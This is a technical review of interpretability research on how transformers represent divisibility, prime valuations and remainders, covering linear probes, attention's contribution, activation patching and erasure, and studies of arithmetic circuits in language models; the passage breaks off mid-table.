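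Primes that don't divide the base took longer to learn. In base 1000, accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 went from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193. Charton sped up learning by including many more small numbers in the training data. The base-10 model then learned 3 by epoch 25, 7 by epoch 220 and 11 by epoch 750, and the number of GCDs it predicted correctly rose from 13 to 48. Telling whether 7 divides a number in base 10 requires combining all its digits, so these models must use more than the last few.

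The model's answers don't show where it combines the digits. The encoder might represent divisibility by 7 separately for each number, or it might represent only whether 7 divides both. Training a linear probe to detect whether 7 divides the first number, and testing it on pairs where 7 does not divide the second, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Squarefree numbers

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it, that is, if all its valuations are 0 or 1. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, trained transformers to recognize squarefree numbers up to 10^13. The transformers received each number as a list of its remainders modulo the first 100 primes rather than as digits.

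These remainders show directly whether 2 divides n, but not whether 4 does. Together they determine n, so a model could in principle compute the correct answer. It could reach about 97% accuracy by checking only divisibility by 4, 9 and 25. Lowry-Duda's best model scored 70.64%, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". With only n mod 2 and n mod 3 as input, a model still reached 70.1%.

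The distribution of squarefree numbers explains the result. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, but only 41% of even numbers are, because half of the even numbers are multiples of 4. Answering "squarefree" exactly when n is odd is therefore right 70.3% of the time. Adding n mod 3 does not improve this rule, because the share of squarefree numbers stays above half for odd multiples of 3 (61%) and below half for even numbers that are not multiples of 3 (46%).

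The best model was scored on 20,000 test numbers, which gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so its accuracy is no evidence that it used anything besides parity. However, its errors suggest that it did. The parity rule would label half of the numbers "not squarefree", but the model gave that label to only 37%. The two can still score about the same because even numbers without small odd prime factors are squarefree nearly half the time, so either label is almost equally likely to be correct for them.

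Lowry-Duda also trained models to output n mod 4 from the 100 remainders, and they did poorly. The squarefree model thus appears to use information about which primes divide n, given directly in the input, to guess whether the square of any prime divides n. A probe for v_2 on its activations could similarly look successful by detecting only parity. To show that the activations encode more than parity, the probe would have to distinguish even numbers with different valuations, such as 70 (v_2 = 1) and 72 (v_2 = 3).

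### Modular exponentiation

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained models to compute a^b modulo c, for c up to 100. Their best models solved about 80% of the test problems. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy for the four moduli divisible by 23 (23, 46, 69 and 92) rose from about 20% to 100%.

A model could plausibly learn the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 together because all four are multiples of 23. The remainder modulo 46 follows from the remainders modulo 2 and 23, the remainder modulo 69 from those modulo 3 and 23, and the remainder modulo 92 from those modulo 4 and 23. A model that could already handle 2, 3 and 4 would need only the remainder modulo 23 to solve all four cases. If this explanation is right, that remainder should become linearly readable during the same 25 epochs, but Africa and colleagues did not fit any probes.

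Africa and colleagues instead plotted the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 along the two or three directions in which the embeddings vary most. Before the jump in accuracy, numbers with the same smallest prime factor formed weak clusters when that factor was small. Even and odd numbers were hardly separated, and numbers with different remainders modulo 5 looked mixed. After the jump, most numbers lay close to the centre of the plot, whichever property they were coloured by.

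Such plots are weak evidence either way. The embeddings have 256 coordinates, and parity could be perfectly readable along a direction the plot leaves out. A few numbers with unusual embeddings could also stretch the axes and make the rest look bunched together. The model writes numbers in base 1000, so it has a token for every integer from 0 to 999. The linear probes that Fu and colleagues fitted to language models' number embeddings could therefore be applied to it unchanged.

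## What does attention contribute?

Only attention can bring information about the 7 in 72 to the last digit, where a probe reads the number. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and at position i each head writes

Σ_{j≤i} A_ij W x_j.

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and W is the same matrix for every position and input. The attention weights A_ij are positive and sum to 1 over j. They come from comparing the query vector at position i with the key vector at each position j. A head's contribution depends largely on whether these weights vary with the digits.

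### Carrying digits and combining them

An attention head with fixed weights can move digit information to a new position, but it can't compute interactions between digits. Suppose a first-layer head always puts 60% of its weight on the tens digit and 40% on the units digit. Its output is a sum of one vector per digit, and so is the residual stream after that output is added. A linear probe at the units digit can then read the tens digit too, but it still can't read divisibility by 4 perfectly, because adding up a separate contribution from each digit isn't enough to determine it.

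Weights that depend on the digits can combine them. Two heads are enough for divisibility by 4, if a start marker precedes the number:

- Head A attends to the tens digit when the units digit is 0, 4 or 8. It writes 1 if the tens digit is even and −1 if it is odd.
- Head B attends to the tens digit when the units digit is 2 or 6. It writes −1 if the tens digit is even and 1 if it is odd.
- In all other cases, a head attends to the start marker and writes 0.

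| n | Head A | Head B | Sum | Divisible by 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 72 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 62 | 0 | −1 | −1 | no |
| 70 | −1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

A linear probe with a cut-off at 1/2 reads the answer from the sum before any MLP has run. Real attention weights never reach exactly 0 or 1, but they can come close enough for this to work.

An MLP can get the same result from a head with fixed weights. Let p be 1 if the tens digit is odd, let q be 1 if the units digit is 2 or 6, and let both be 0 otherwise. An even number is divisible by 4 exactly when p = q, and the MLP can compute

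p + q − 2 max(0, p + q − 1),

which is 0 when p = q and 1 when they differ. For 72, both are 1 and the result is 0. The head only has to bring p to the position where the model already has q.

### Sums that stop and sums that wrap around

Since a head adds vectors, it suits quantities that add. The valuation of a product is one of them:

v_p(ab) = v_p(a) + v_p(b)

The valuation of a product is the sum of its factors' valuations. For example, 12 · 6 = 72, and v_2(72) = v_2(12) + v_2(6) = 2 + 1 = 3. If each operand's vector has its valuation as a coordinate, an attention head that puts half its weight on each operand writes half the product's valuation. A linear probe can read this without any nonlinear step.

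The attention weights have to be equal, however. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, valuations of 3 and 0 give 2.1, while 0 and 3 give 0.9, although both products have valuation 3. A head also writes an average of the valuations instead of their total. The products 2 · 2 and 2 · 2 · 2 both give an average of 1, so if the number of factors varies, the model must also keep track of that number.

In arithmetic modulo p^k, the sum is at most k. The table shows this for modulus 16, where the remainder 0 gets the maximum value, 4.

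| Product | Remainder modulo 16 | Sum of valuations | Valuation, capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 · 6 = 72 | 8 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 12 · 12 = 144 | 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| 8 · 8 = 64 | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 |

A classifier can handle the cap by dividing the uncapped sums into intervals and assigning every sum of 4 or more to the top class.

Remainders are different, because a linear probe cannot recover even the parity of a sum from features that only add up one contribution per operand. The sums 2 + 4 and 3 + 5 are even, while 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 are odd. Both pairs use 2 and 3 as the first operand and 4 and 5 as the second, so the argument that ruled out a linear probe for divisibility by 4 on additive digit features also applies.

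Fourier features don't avoid this, because the cosine of a sum contains products:

cos(2π(a + b)/m) = cos(2πa/m) cos(2πb/m) − sin(2πa/m) sin(2πb/m)

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo a prime. The model's output weights use about ten directions in the MLP activations, one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies. Along those directions, the activations closely follow the cosine and sine of a + b at the corresponding frequency.

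The remainder of a product leads to the same difficulty. Modulo 11, every nonzero remainder is a power of 2, so multiplying remainders means adding exponents. For example, 4 · 8 = 2² · 2³ = 2⁵, which leaves remainder 10. For 7 · 3, the exponents are 7 and 8, which sum to 15. Exponents wrap around at 10 because 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1, so 15 becomes 5 and the remainder is again 10. A linear classifier can't read this sum because the exponents wrap around, though it can read a sum of valuations, which stops at its cap.

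Addition also removes the advantage of valuations. When two numbers have different valuations, their sum has the smaller one. When the valuations are equal, they don't determine the sum's valuation. For example, 27, 43 and 45 all have v_2 = 0, but 27 + 45 = 72 has v_2 = 3 and 27 + 43 = 70 has v_2 = 1.

The valuation of a greatest common divisor (GCD) is the smaller of the two operands' valuations. Adding the valuations isn't enough to find it, because the pairs (0, 2) and (1, 1) have the same sum but different minima. An attention head can instead add yes-or-no coordinates that indicate whether each power of p divides an operand. For each power, the total is 2 only when that power divides both operands, so linear probes, one for each power, can read the GCD's valuation after attention alone.

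### How to measure attention's share

The most direct method is to fit the same kind of probe to the residual stream before a layer, after the attention block adds its output, and after the MLP block adds its own. The table gives the best possible accuracy at the last digit for the numbers 0 to 99, written as two digits with one token per digit.

| Target | Last digit only | Both digits, not combined | Both digits, combined |
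|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| v_2, capped at 2 | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| n mod 4 | 50% | 80% | 100% |

Before the first attention block, a probe can score at most the percentage in the first column. If the block has fixed attention weights, the limit after attention is the percentage in the second column, and only the MLP can raise the score further. A score of 97% on divisibility by 4 right after the first attention block would mean that the attention weights depend on the digits.

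A rise from 75% to 90% is much weaker evidence about training, because attention in an untrained network usually spreads its weight over all positions and so already brings in information about the tens digit.

A probe on the attention output a alone tests only what the block writes. For example, divisibility by 20 requires a last digit of 0 and an even tens digit. If the stream holds the units digit and the attention output holds only the tens digit, neither vector is enough, but a probe on their sum could be perfect. Conversely, a block can write information that the stream already contains, so a high score on a alone doesn't show that attention added anything new.

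Researchers can also probe each head in the block separately. In a model with 128 coordinates and four heads, each head usually writes into a 32-dimensional subspace. A probe on one head can therefore memorize less than a probe on the whole block, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Because the residual stream adds up the blocks' outputs, we can also split a single fitted probe's score into a contribution from each block. This explains that probe's prediction, but it doesn't show that attention was the only source of the information. A new probe fitted without the attention output might find the same information elsewhere in the stream.

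To test whether information comes from a particular position, a researcher can block attention to it and run the model again. If the probe for n mod 4 drops to 50% accuracy when the last position can't attend to the tens digit, the tens digit must have arrived by that route. However, blocking also makes the remaining attention weights grow so that they still sum to 1, which changes the scale of what the head copies from other positions. In deeper models, the blocked information can still reach the last position through a position between it and the tens digit.

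### Probes after an attention block

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, compared probes after the attention and MLP blocks of one-layer transformers. One model computed (a² − b²) mod 113 from the tokens a and b, followed by a marker where it gives the answer. The answer also equals (a + b)(a − b) mod 113, so probes at the marker tested for the terms of the first formula and the factors of the second, all modulo 113.

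| Probe after the attention block | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

After the MLP block, all the probes did worse on the squares. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the attention block computes them.

A simpler explanation for the linear probes' results is that attention copies the operands' vectors to the last position. The model has 128 coordinates and a has only 113 possible values, so a linear probe could then memorize any labels for a. Testing on new pairs does not rule this out, because the operands in those pairs also appeared in training.

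A second model makes this explanation more convincing. It computed (a² + b) mod 113, which requires b but not b², yet linear probes still read b² with 100% accuracy. They also read a² almost perfectly from very early in training, thousands of epochs before the model could solve new problems. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that each operand's identity determines its square.

Circuit probing was designed to avoid this. It searches for a subset of a block's weights whose outputs form one cluster per value of the target, then assigns each new output to the nearest of a few stored examples, one per value. For example, 4 and 109 have the same square modulo 113, but a stored example for 4 helps classify 109 only if the selected weights produce similar outputs for both. Weights that only identified the operand would therefore score about 50%. In the second model, whose task doesn't use b², circuit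 probing scored 54.9% on b², so the block did not group numbers by their square.

The 99% score on a² in the first model is therefore better evidence than the linear probe's 100%, but it doesn't show that attention did the squaring. A head applies the same linear map to every operand, so the embeddings probably already placed 4 and 109 together along some directions, which the attention block then selected.

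The scores near zero for a + b are expected if attention only carries the operands. Alone, they can't rule out the formula (a + b)(a − b), because the MLP might compute the sum internally. In a more informative training experiment, the trained model learned to compute a² faster than a new model did, but learned a + b more slowly.

Lepori and colleagues also probed the outputs of the blocks separately and report extremely similar results to those on the stream. For the attention block, this is almost inevitable because the last token is the same marker in every problem, so the stream at that position is constant before attention. Attention's output is added to that constant vector, which a probe's offset can absorb. When a probe is applied at the last digit of a number instead, the stream already contains that digit before attention, so probing the stream and probing the attention output can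 give very different results.

### Choosing what to carry

A third model from Lepori and colleagues had to select which remainders to use for each task. Its input was a task token, three numbers a, b and c, and a separator. The answer to Task 1 depended on a mod 29 and b mod 31, and the answer to Task 2 depended on a mod 29 and c mod 23. After the attention block, linear probes at the separator could recover the two remainders needed for the given task, but not the remainder of the unused number. Nonlinear probes could recover that remainder too, so some information about the unused number had reached the separator in a form that linear probes could not decode.

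With only one layer, the query at the separator is the same for both tasks. The task token can't make a head prefer b to c, but it can draw the head's weight to itself and leave little for either. One head could then carry b and switch off in Task 2, while another carries c and switches off in Task 1. The weights that circuit probing selected fit this picture, since those for b mod 31 were mostly in one head and those for c mod 23 in another, though both sets extended to other heads. Removing them had the following effect on accuracy:

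| Weights removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For a mod 29 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| For b mod 31 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| For c mod 23 | 48% | 4.8% |

The separation is only partial, because each task also lost much of its accuracy when the other task's weights were gone.

Attention can also select by distance. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number is

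x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) mod m.

Such sequences look random, but when m = 2^w their last binary digits repeat quickly. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 8 and a first value of 1, the sequence is 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, and then it repeats. Its remainders modulo 2 alternate, and its remainders modulo 4 repeat every four steps. In any such sequence that runs through all m values, numbers 2^k steps apart have the same remainder modulo 2^k.

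For m = 2048, a model with one layer and one head attended most strongly to the number 2^k steps before the one it was predicting, where k was the largest value that the sequence so far allowed. It could then copy the last k binary digits, which the two numbers share and which also determine the valuation v_2 up to a cap of k. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, as each longer step became available.

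To test this, Tao and colleagues blocked attention to everything except the most strongly attended position. The model could still produce the last k binary digits, which give the remainder modulo 2^k, but not the higher ones. Allowing attention to the two strongest positions improved the copying of the last digits, but the model still did poorly on the higher digits, so computing them depended on many weakly attended positions.

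When the modulus varied between sequences, a four-layer model used different heads for different primes. Tao and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual first-layer heads along their two main directions of variation. One head grouped the numbers by remainder modulo 14, another modulo 4 and a third modulo 3. They did not fit probes, so the plots don't show how accurately a probe could read these remainders for held-out numbers. The plots use the first position of a sequence, where a head can attend only to the number itself, so the grouping has to come from the head's matrix W acting on that number's embedding.

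The heads did affect the model's predictions. When Tao and colleagues replaced the modulo-14 head's output with its average, the model could no longer predict the base-7 digits of numbers in sequences whose modulus was a multiple of 49. Its predictions for the base-2 and base-3 digits got worse but stayed above chance.

### Multiplication modulo 165

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the sum rule for valuations. It studies one-layer transformers trained to compute ab mod n, mainly for n = 165 = 3 · 5 · 11. The model's input is a, b and an equals sign, and it learned the full multiplication table from 30% of the entries.

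They sort the remainders into classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. The class of a number indicates which of the primes 3, 5 and 11 divide it:

| GCD with 165 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 33 | 55 | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders in the class | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The class of a product is the least common multiple of its factors' classes. For example, 6 is in class 3, 10 is in class 5, and their product, 60, is in class 15.

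Earlier work explained similar models as scoring a candidate answer c by testing whether ab times the inverse of c is 1. This test fails when c has no inverse, as with 5 modulo 165. The classes could solve this problem because, as Chen and colleagues point out, each class has its own substitute for 1, and every member has an inverse relative to it. Modulo 15, for instance, the class of 3 is 3, 6, 9 and 12, and 6 takes the place of 1 because multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged. Since 12 · 3 = 36 has remainder 6, 3 serves as the inverse of 12. Chen and colleagues propose that the model first determines the class of the product and then chooses within that class.

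Their evidence comes from the structure of the weights and activations, and they call it only correlational. They fitted no probes for divisibility or valuation, measured no accuracies before and after the attention and MLP blocks, and removed no heads. In the embeddings, members of one class occupy fewer dimensions than equally large random sets of numbers. Within the class of invertible numbers, eight of 79 frequencies account for 97.0% of the variance.

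The attention weights also follow the classes. When Chen and colleagues sorted the operands by class, one head's weight on operand *a* formed blocks that matched the class boundaries, while the other three heads showed finer patterns. The coarse blocks also appeared in models trained from other random starting points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first head identifies the structure relevant to the output. The blocks support a more modest claim. The query at the equals sign is the same for every problem, and this head pays almost no attention to the equals sign itself. Its weight on a is therefore approximately

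1 / (1 + e^{s(b) − s(a)}),

where s(a) and s(b) are scores that the head computes separately for each operand. If each score depends mostly on the operand's own class, the blocks appear automatically. The head needn't determine the class of the product.

The choice of modulus also leaves the sum rule untested. All four moduli studied by Chen and colleagues (113, 143, 154 and 165) are squarefree, so each valuation is capped at 1. Adding two such valuations and capping the result gives the same answer as taking the larger one. A head could therefore detect whether the product is divisible by 11 by attending to whichever operand is a multiple of 11. The two rules differ modulo 16, since 12 · 6 has v_2 = 3 but the larger valuation of its factors is 2. Chen and colleagues leave moduli with repeated prime factors to future work.

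The scores predicted by the paper's theory explain 99.4% of the variance in the model's output scores for products in class 55 and 71.2% for products in class 1, the largest class. This comparison covers only candidates from the correct class, so it tests how the model chooses among them but not how it rules out answers with the wrong divisors, which is the part that concerns divisibility.

The most direct evidence on attention comes from a model without it. Chen and colleagues concatenated the embeddings of a and b and passed them to an MLP of the same size. This model learned the table faster and performed equally well. For this task, attention is evidently unnecessary if the two operands are brought together some other way.

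Linear probes at the equals sign of a model trained modulo 128 or 162 could properly test whether attention adds valuations. If it does, a probe should recover the product's capped valuation right after the attention block, and the full remainder only after the MLP. The test would have to hold out whole operand values so that the probe can't memorize them.

### Dividing by looking up a position

Attention can in principle do more than any of these trained models appear to do. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, construct a transformer block that divides by 2. It represents a number v by a vector of length 1:

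φ(v) = (v, 1, −v, −1) / √(2v² + 2)

The inner product of φ(u) and φ(v) is 1 only when u = v, so an attention head can use it to match a query to a key. Each earlier position j has key φ(2j) and value φ(j). The query at the current position is φ(v − 1), and the head returns the value whose key is closest to it.

For v = 7, the head searches for φ(6), which exactly matches the key at position 3, so it returns 3, the whole part of 7/2. For v = 6, it searches for φ(5), which lies between the keys φ(4) and φ(6). The key φ(6) is slightly closer, so the head again returns 3. The block then doubles the result and compares it with v. Doubling 3 gives 6, which equals v when v = 6 but not when v = 7, so 6 is even and 7 is odd. The method requires v to be no larger than the current position, so that the position it needs exists.

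The vector φ(v) encodes little more than the value of v, and no linear probe can read parity from that value alone. After one block, parity is available. The construction also extends to valuations. Starting from 72, repeating the step gives the sequence 72, 36, 18, 9, which has three even numbers before the first odd one, so v_2(72) = 3. A stack of K such blocks would make the last K binary digits readable, and with them the valuation up to a cap of K. For a general divisor m, Li and colleagues sketch a version in which each position tests whether it is a multiple of m, and the current position attends to the nearest multiple.

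This proof shows that suitable weights exist, but no one trained the model. The construction assumes attention that puts all its weight on the best match and arithmetic that becomes more precise as sequences get longer. Near v = 1000, the inner product of neighbouring vectors differs from 1 by about 5 · 10⁻¹³, far less than the usual 16- and 32-bit number formats can resolve. Trained models are therefore unlikely to use this method for large numbers.

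### Large attention weights and large effects

Attention weights are an unreliable guide to which positions matter. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to predict whether an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, has rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input is a sequence of 128 numbers. For most primes p, the number at position p comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo p, and the numbers at prime positions determine all the others.

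Konda trained 50 two-layer models. Of the 200 heads in their first layers, 198 attended more to prime positions than to composite ones. In one representative model, Konda measured the effect of each position by copying the activation at that position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. An effect of 1 would mean that copying the activation changed the output completely.

| Position | Attention weight in one first-layer head | Effect of copying the activation |
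|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |

Position 11 had the largest weight but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects, while position 31 had the largest effect and almost no weight. Such mismatches can occur because a head's contribution is the weight times the vector W x_j, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. The table also covers only one of four heads in that layer. Similarly, for remainder probes, a plot in which the last position attends strongly to the tens digit doesn't establish that the tens digit affects what the probe reads.

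Konda also reports that the attention heads account for less than 15% of the variance in the models' output scores, while the MLP in the second layer contributes the most. This figure covers only the heads' direct contribution to the output. The heads also supply the information that the MLP processes. The model gives its answer at an extra token that is the same for every curve, so all the information about the curve that a probe could read at that position arrived through attention.

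## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read a remainder from a network's activations even when that remainder has no effect on the network's answers. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activation and run the rest of the model. The results so far are mixed. In three language models, addition depends on a set of circles that includes ones with periods 2, 5 and 10. In a small transformer trained to extract digits, a probe reads several quantities almost perfectly at one position, but the model doesn't pass them from there to the positions where it writes the answer.

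### Erasing, patching and replacing

Erasure removes the direction that a probe uses. If u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the activation h becomes

h − (h·u)u.

The new activation has no component along u, so the probe gives every input the same score. If the model's accuracy then falls much more than it does after erasing comparable directions, the output depends on something along u at that layer and position.

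Setting the component to 0 can do damage of its own. Suppose it is 51 for even numbers and 49 for odd ones. Erasure moves every activation by about 50, and the model may fail because of that jump rather than because it lost parity. Replacing the component with its average, 50, avoids the problem. For several directions at once, stored as the columns of an orthonormal matrix P, the formula is

h − PPᵀ(h − h̄),

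where h̄ is the average activation.

If erasure has no effect, the model may still use the quantity. It may hold a second copy, which would explain why erasing parity from Gomezjurado's Collatz encoder eventually made little difference. Even if there is only one copy, the quantity can still be recoverable after erasure. On a circle of period 5, a probe for divisibility by 5 uses the direction of cos(2πn/5). Erasing it leaves sin(2πn/5), which is 0 for multiples of 5 and ±0.59 or ±0.95 for all other numbers. An MLP block can separate 0 from the values on either side, although a linear probe can't.

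Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on another input, called the donor:

h + PPᵀ(h_donor − h)

Suppose the prompt is "72+5=", the donor number is 47, and P spans the directions of a last-digit probe. An answer of 77 means the swap had no effect, while 82 means the model treated the 72 as 77. Copying the donor's whole activation should give 52, which would show only that the model gets the number from that position. Patching is a more specific test than erasure because a successful patch should produce a particular new answer. But if the model also stores the size of 72 in other directions, the patched activation combines that size with the last digit of 47, a mixture that no ordinary input produces.

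Patching a subspace can even create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is 0 for every ordinary input, but changing it would affect a later layer. Patching an odd number from an even donor along u = (1, 1)/√2 changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in the second coordinate alters the output, although neither coordinate normally carries parity to the output. Kumar and colleagues note that comparisons with random subspaces don't rule this out.

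The third method replaces the activation for 72 with the value that a fitted formula, such as one for a circle, gives for 72. If the model still answers correctly, the formula preserves enough information for the task, in a form the later layers can use. The formula may not be necessary, because the discarded part of the activation might have been enough by itself. If the formula combines several circles, a correct answer also doesn't show which circle mattered.

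### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark used all three methods to study how GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. Their formula for the activation at the token of a number a is

helix(a) = C · B(a),

where B(a) lists a itself and the pairs cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine functions. Linear regression finds the matrix C that best maps them to the activations.

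To test the fit for 27 + 45, one can run the model on "30+45=", replace the activation at the 30 with helix(27), and measure the rise in the logit of 72, the score that softmax turns into a probability. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts at each layer. For addition and five other tasks, the table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J with the real activation. The other columns give the largest average rise with each substitute, as a percentage of that figure.

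| Task | Rise with the real activation | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| 1.5 · a | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

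On addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the polynomial achieves 37%. The polynomial also determines a, since it uses the powers of a up to the ninth, so the helix must do better because of how it represents a. On division by 5, the two do equally well, and the principal components (the directions of greatest variation in the real activations) do better than both.

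The row for a mod 2 is not direct evidence about parity. The polynomial fit achieves 90% of the full effect, yet a linear probe on it could get parity right for at most 55% of the numbers, because a weighted sum of those nine powers changes sign at most nine times between 0 and 99. The measure counts any rise in the correct answer's logit, so a patch that raised the logits of both 0 and 1 would also score well.

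The evidence is much stronger for addition. The helix kept its advantage when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Erasing the helix's directions hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as erasing the whole activation. The patch also worked much better after the first layer than on the embedding, which suggests that the first layer reshapes the number's representation before the model adds.

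These tests mostly treat the line and the four circles as one unit, but fits with fewer circles give some information about the individual periods. In Pythia, the best fit with one circle uses period 100, the best with two adds period 10, and the best with three adds period 5. The parity feature, with period 2, is therefore added last.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the equals sign. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, replacing the activation at the equals sign with the nine-function fit for a + b works better than using 27 principal components.

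GPT-J's mistakes fit this explanation. When it gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%, so the last digit is usually right. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The fit for a + b was weaker in Llama, which they suspect also uses other methods.

Later experiments on Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues found 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 that use Fourier features to compute the sum. To change the model's answer by steering these features, they had to scale the intervention by a factor of 10. They take this to mean that the features alone may not fully override the later computation.

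Fourier features also explain some models much better than others. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which accepts text and images. They used gradient descent to find 22 directions in layer 43 of 48, rather than starting from a probe. Swapping the activations' components along these directions between two prompts also swapped the answers in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or an image. The 11 directions most like Fourier features recovered only 23% of that effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figure was 84%.

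### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival account, in which language models combine many simple rules, each held by a single MLP neuron. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is highly active in subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For "226−68=", it raises the logits of the correct answer, 158, and of nearby numbers. Neurons that follow other rules also raise the logit of 158, and the model outputs the answer with the highest combined logit.

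Patching identified the components that affect the answer by replacing the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its output on another problem. Keeping these components and setting all the others to their average outputs preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. Within the middle and late MLP blocks, keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough. The answer could be decoded with linear probes at the last position from layer 16 onward, where these blocks operate.

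Nikankin and colleagues then compared the problems that activate each neuron most with the problems to which a rule applies. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they assigned the rule to the neuron. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. This evidence is only correlational, and a high match rate is less surprising because they chose the kinds of rules by inspecting activation patterns. They also switched off all the neurons for one rule and compared accuracy on problems where the rule applies with accuracy on problems where it doesn't. They conclude that the combination of rules explains most of the model's accuracy.

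The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(n − 2)/10), read from the circle of period 10, and the neuron is active only when this input exceeds 0.9. The input is 1 when the result n ends in 2 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron implements the rule "the result ends in 2". Ten such neurons, one for each last digit, would read n mod 10 from the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found something similar in GPT-J, a model that both groups studied. When they replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with fitted periodic functions of a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

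Researchers still disagree about whether these neurons form one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues find that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation are important only for that operation, which is evidence against a single general procedure. The model could use a remainder in either case. Erasing n mod 10 would disable every rule that depends on the last digit, however many neurons implement those rules.

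### Readable quantities that the model doesn't pass on

The strongest case against inferring that a model uses what a probe reads comes from *Represented Is Not Computed*. Its ten-layer transformers receive a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a position D, and output the digit of N at that position in base B. This digit is ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B, so when D is 0 it is the remainder N mod B. For N = 72, B = 2 and D = 3, 72/8 is 9 and 9 mod 2 is 1, so the answer is 1, the fourth binary digit of 72 from the right. Three trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data.

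The formula suggests a sequence of steps, and linear probes seem to find each one. The prompt lists N, B and D in that order, so attention can bring all three together at the token for D. There, the probes predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. At the output in layer 9, they predicted the final answer with an R² of 0.94. A regression on the three input numbers alone reached only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33, respectively.

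For B^D, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained networks' R² and a perfect score. It closed 89% of the gap for the answer, but at most 33% for the quotients. Much of the high score for the quotient therefore comes from the architecture and the inputs.

The experimenters first blocked attention from the output positions to the token for D, to find out what the output takes from it. Accuracy was still 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked and 91.04% with layers 2 to 9 blocked. It fell to 35.06% when they also blocked layer 1, close to the 32.06% that remained with every layer blocked. The output therefore depends mostly on information taken from that token in the early layers. The test doesn't show what that information is, since the quotient is already readable in those layers.

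Patching does identify it. The model ran on one prompt, but whenever the output positions attended to the token for D, they received the keys and values from a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three numbers. The table shows example donors for N = 72, B = 2 and D = 3, and gives the results over all tested prompts.

| Donor | Donor's quotient, rounded down | Donor's answer | Model keeps its own answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
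|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 64 instead of 72 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
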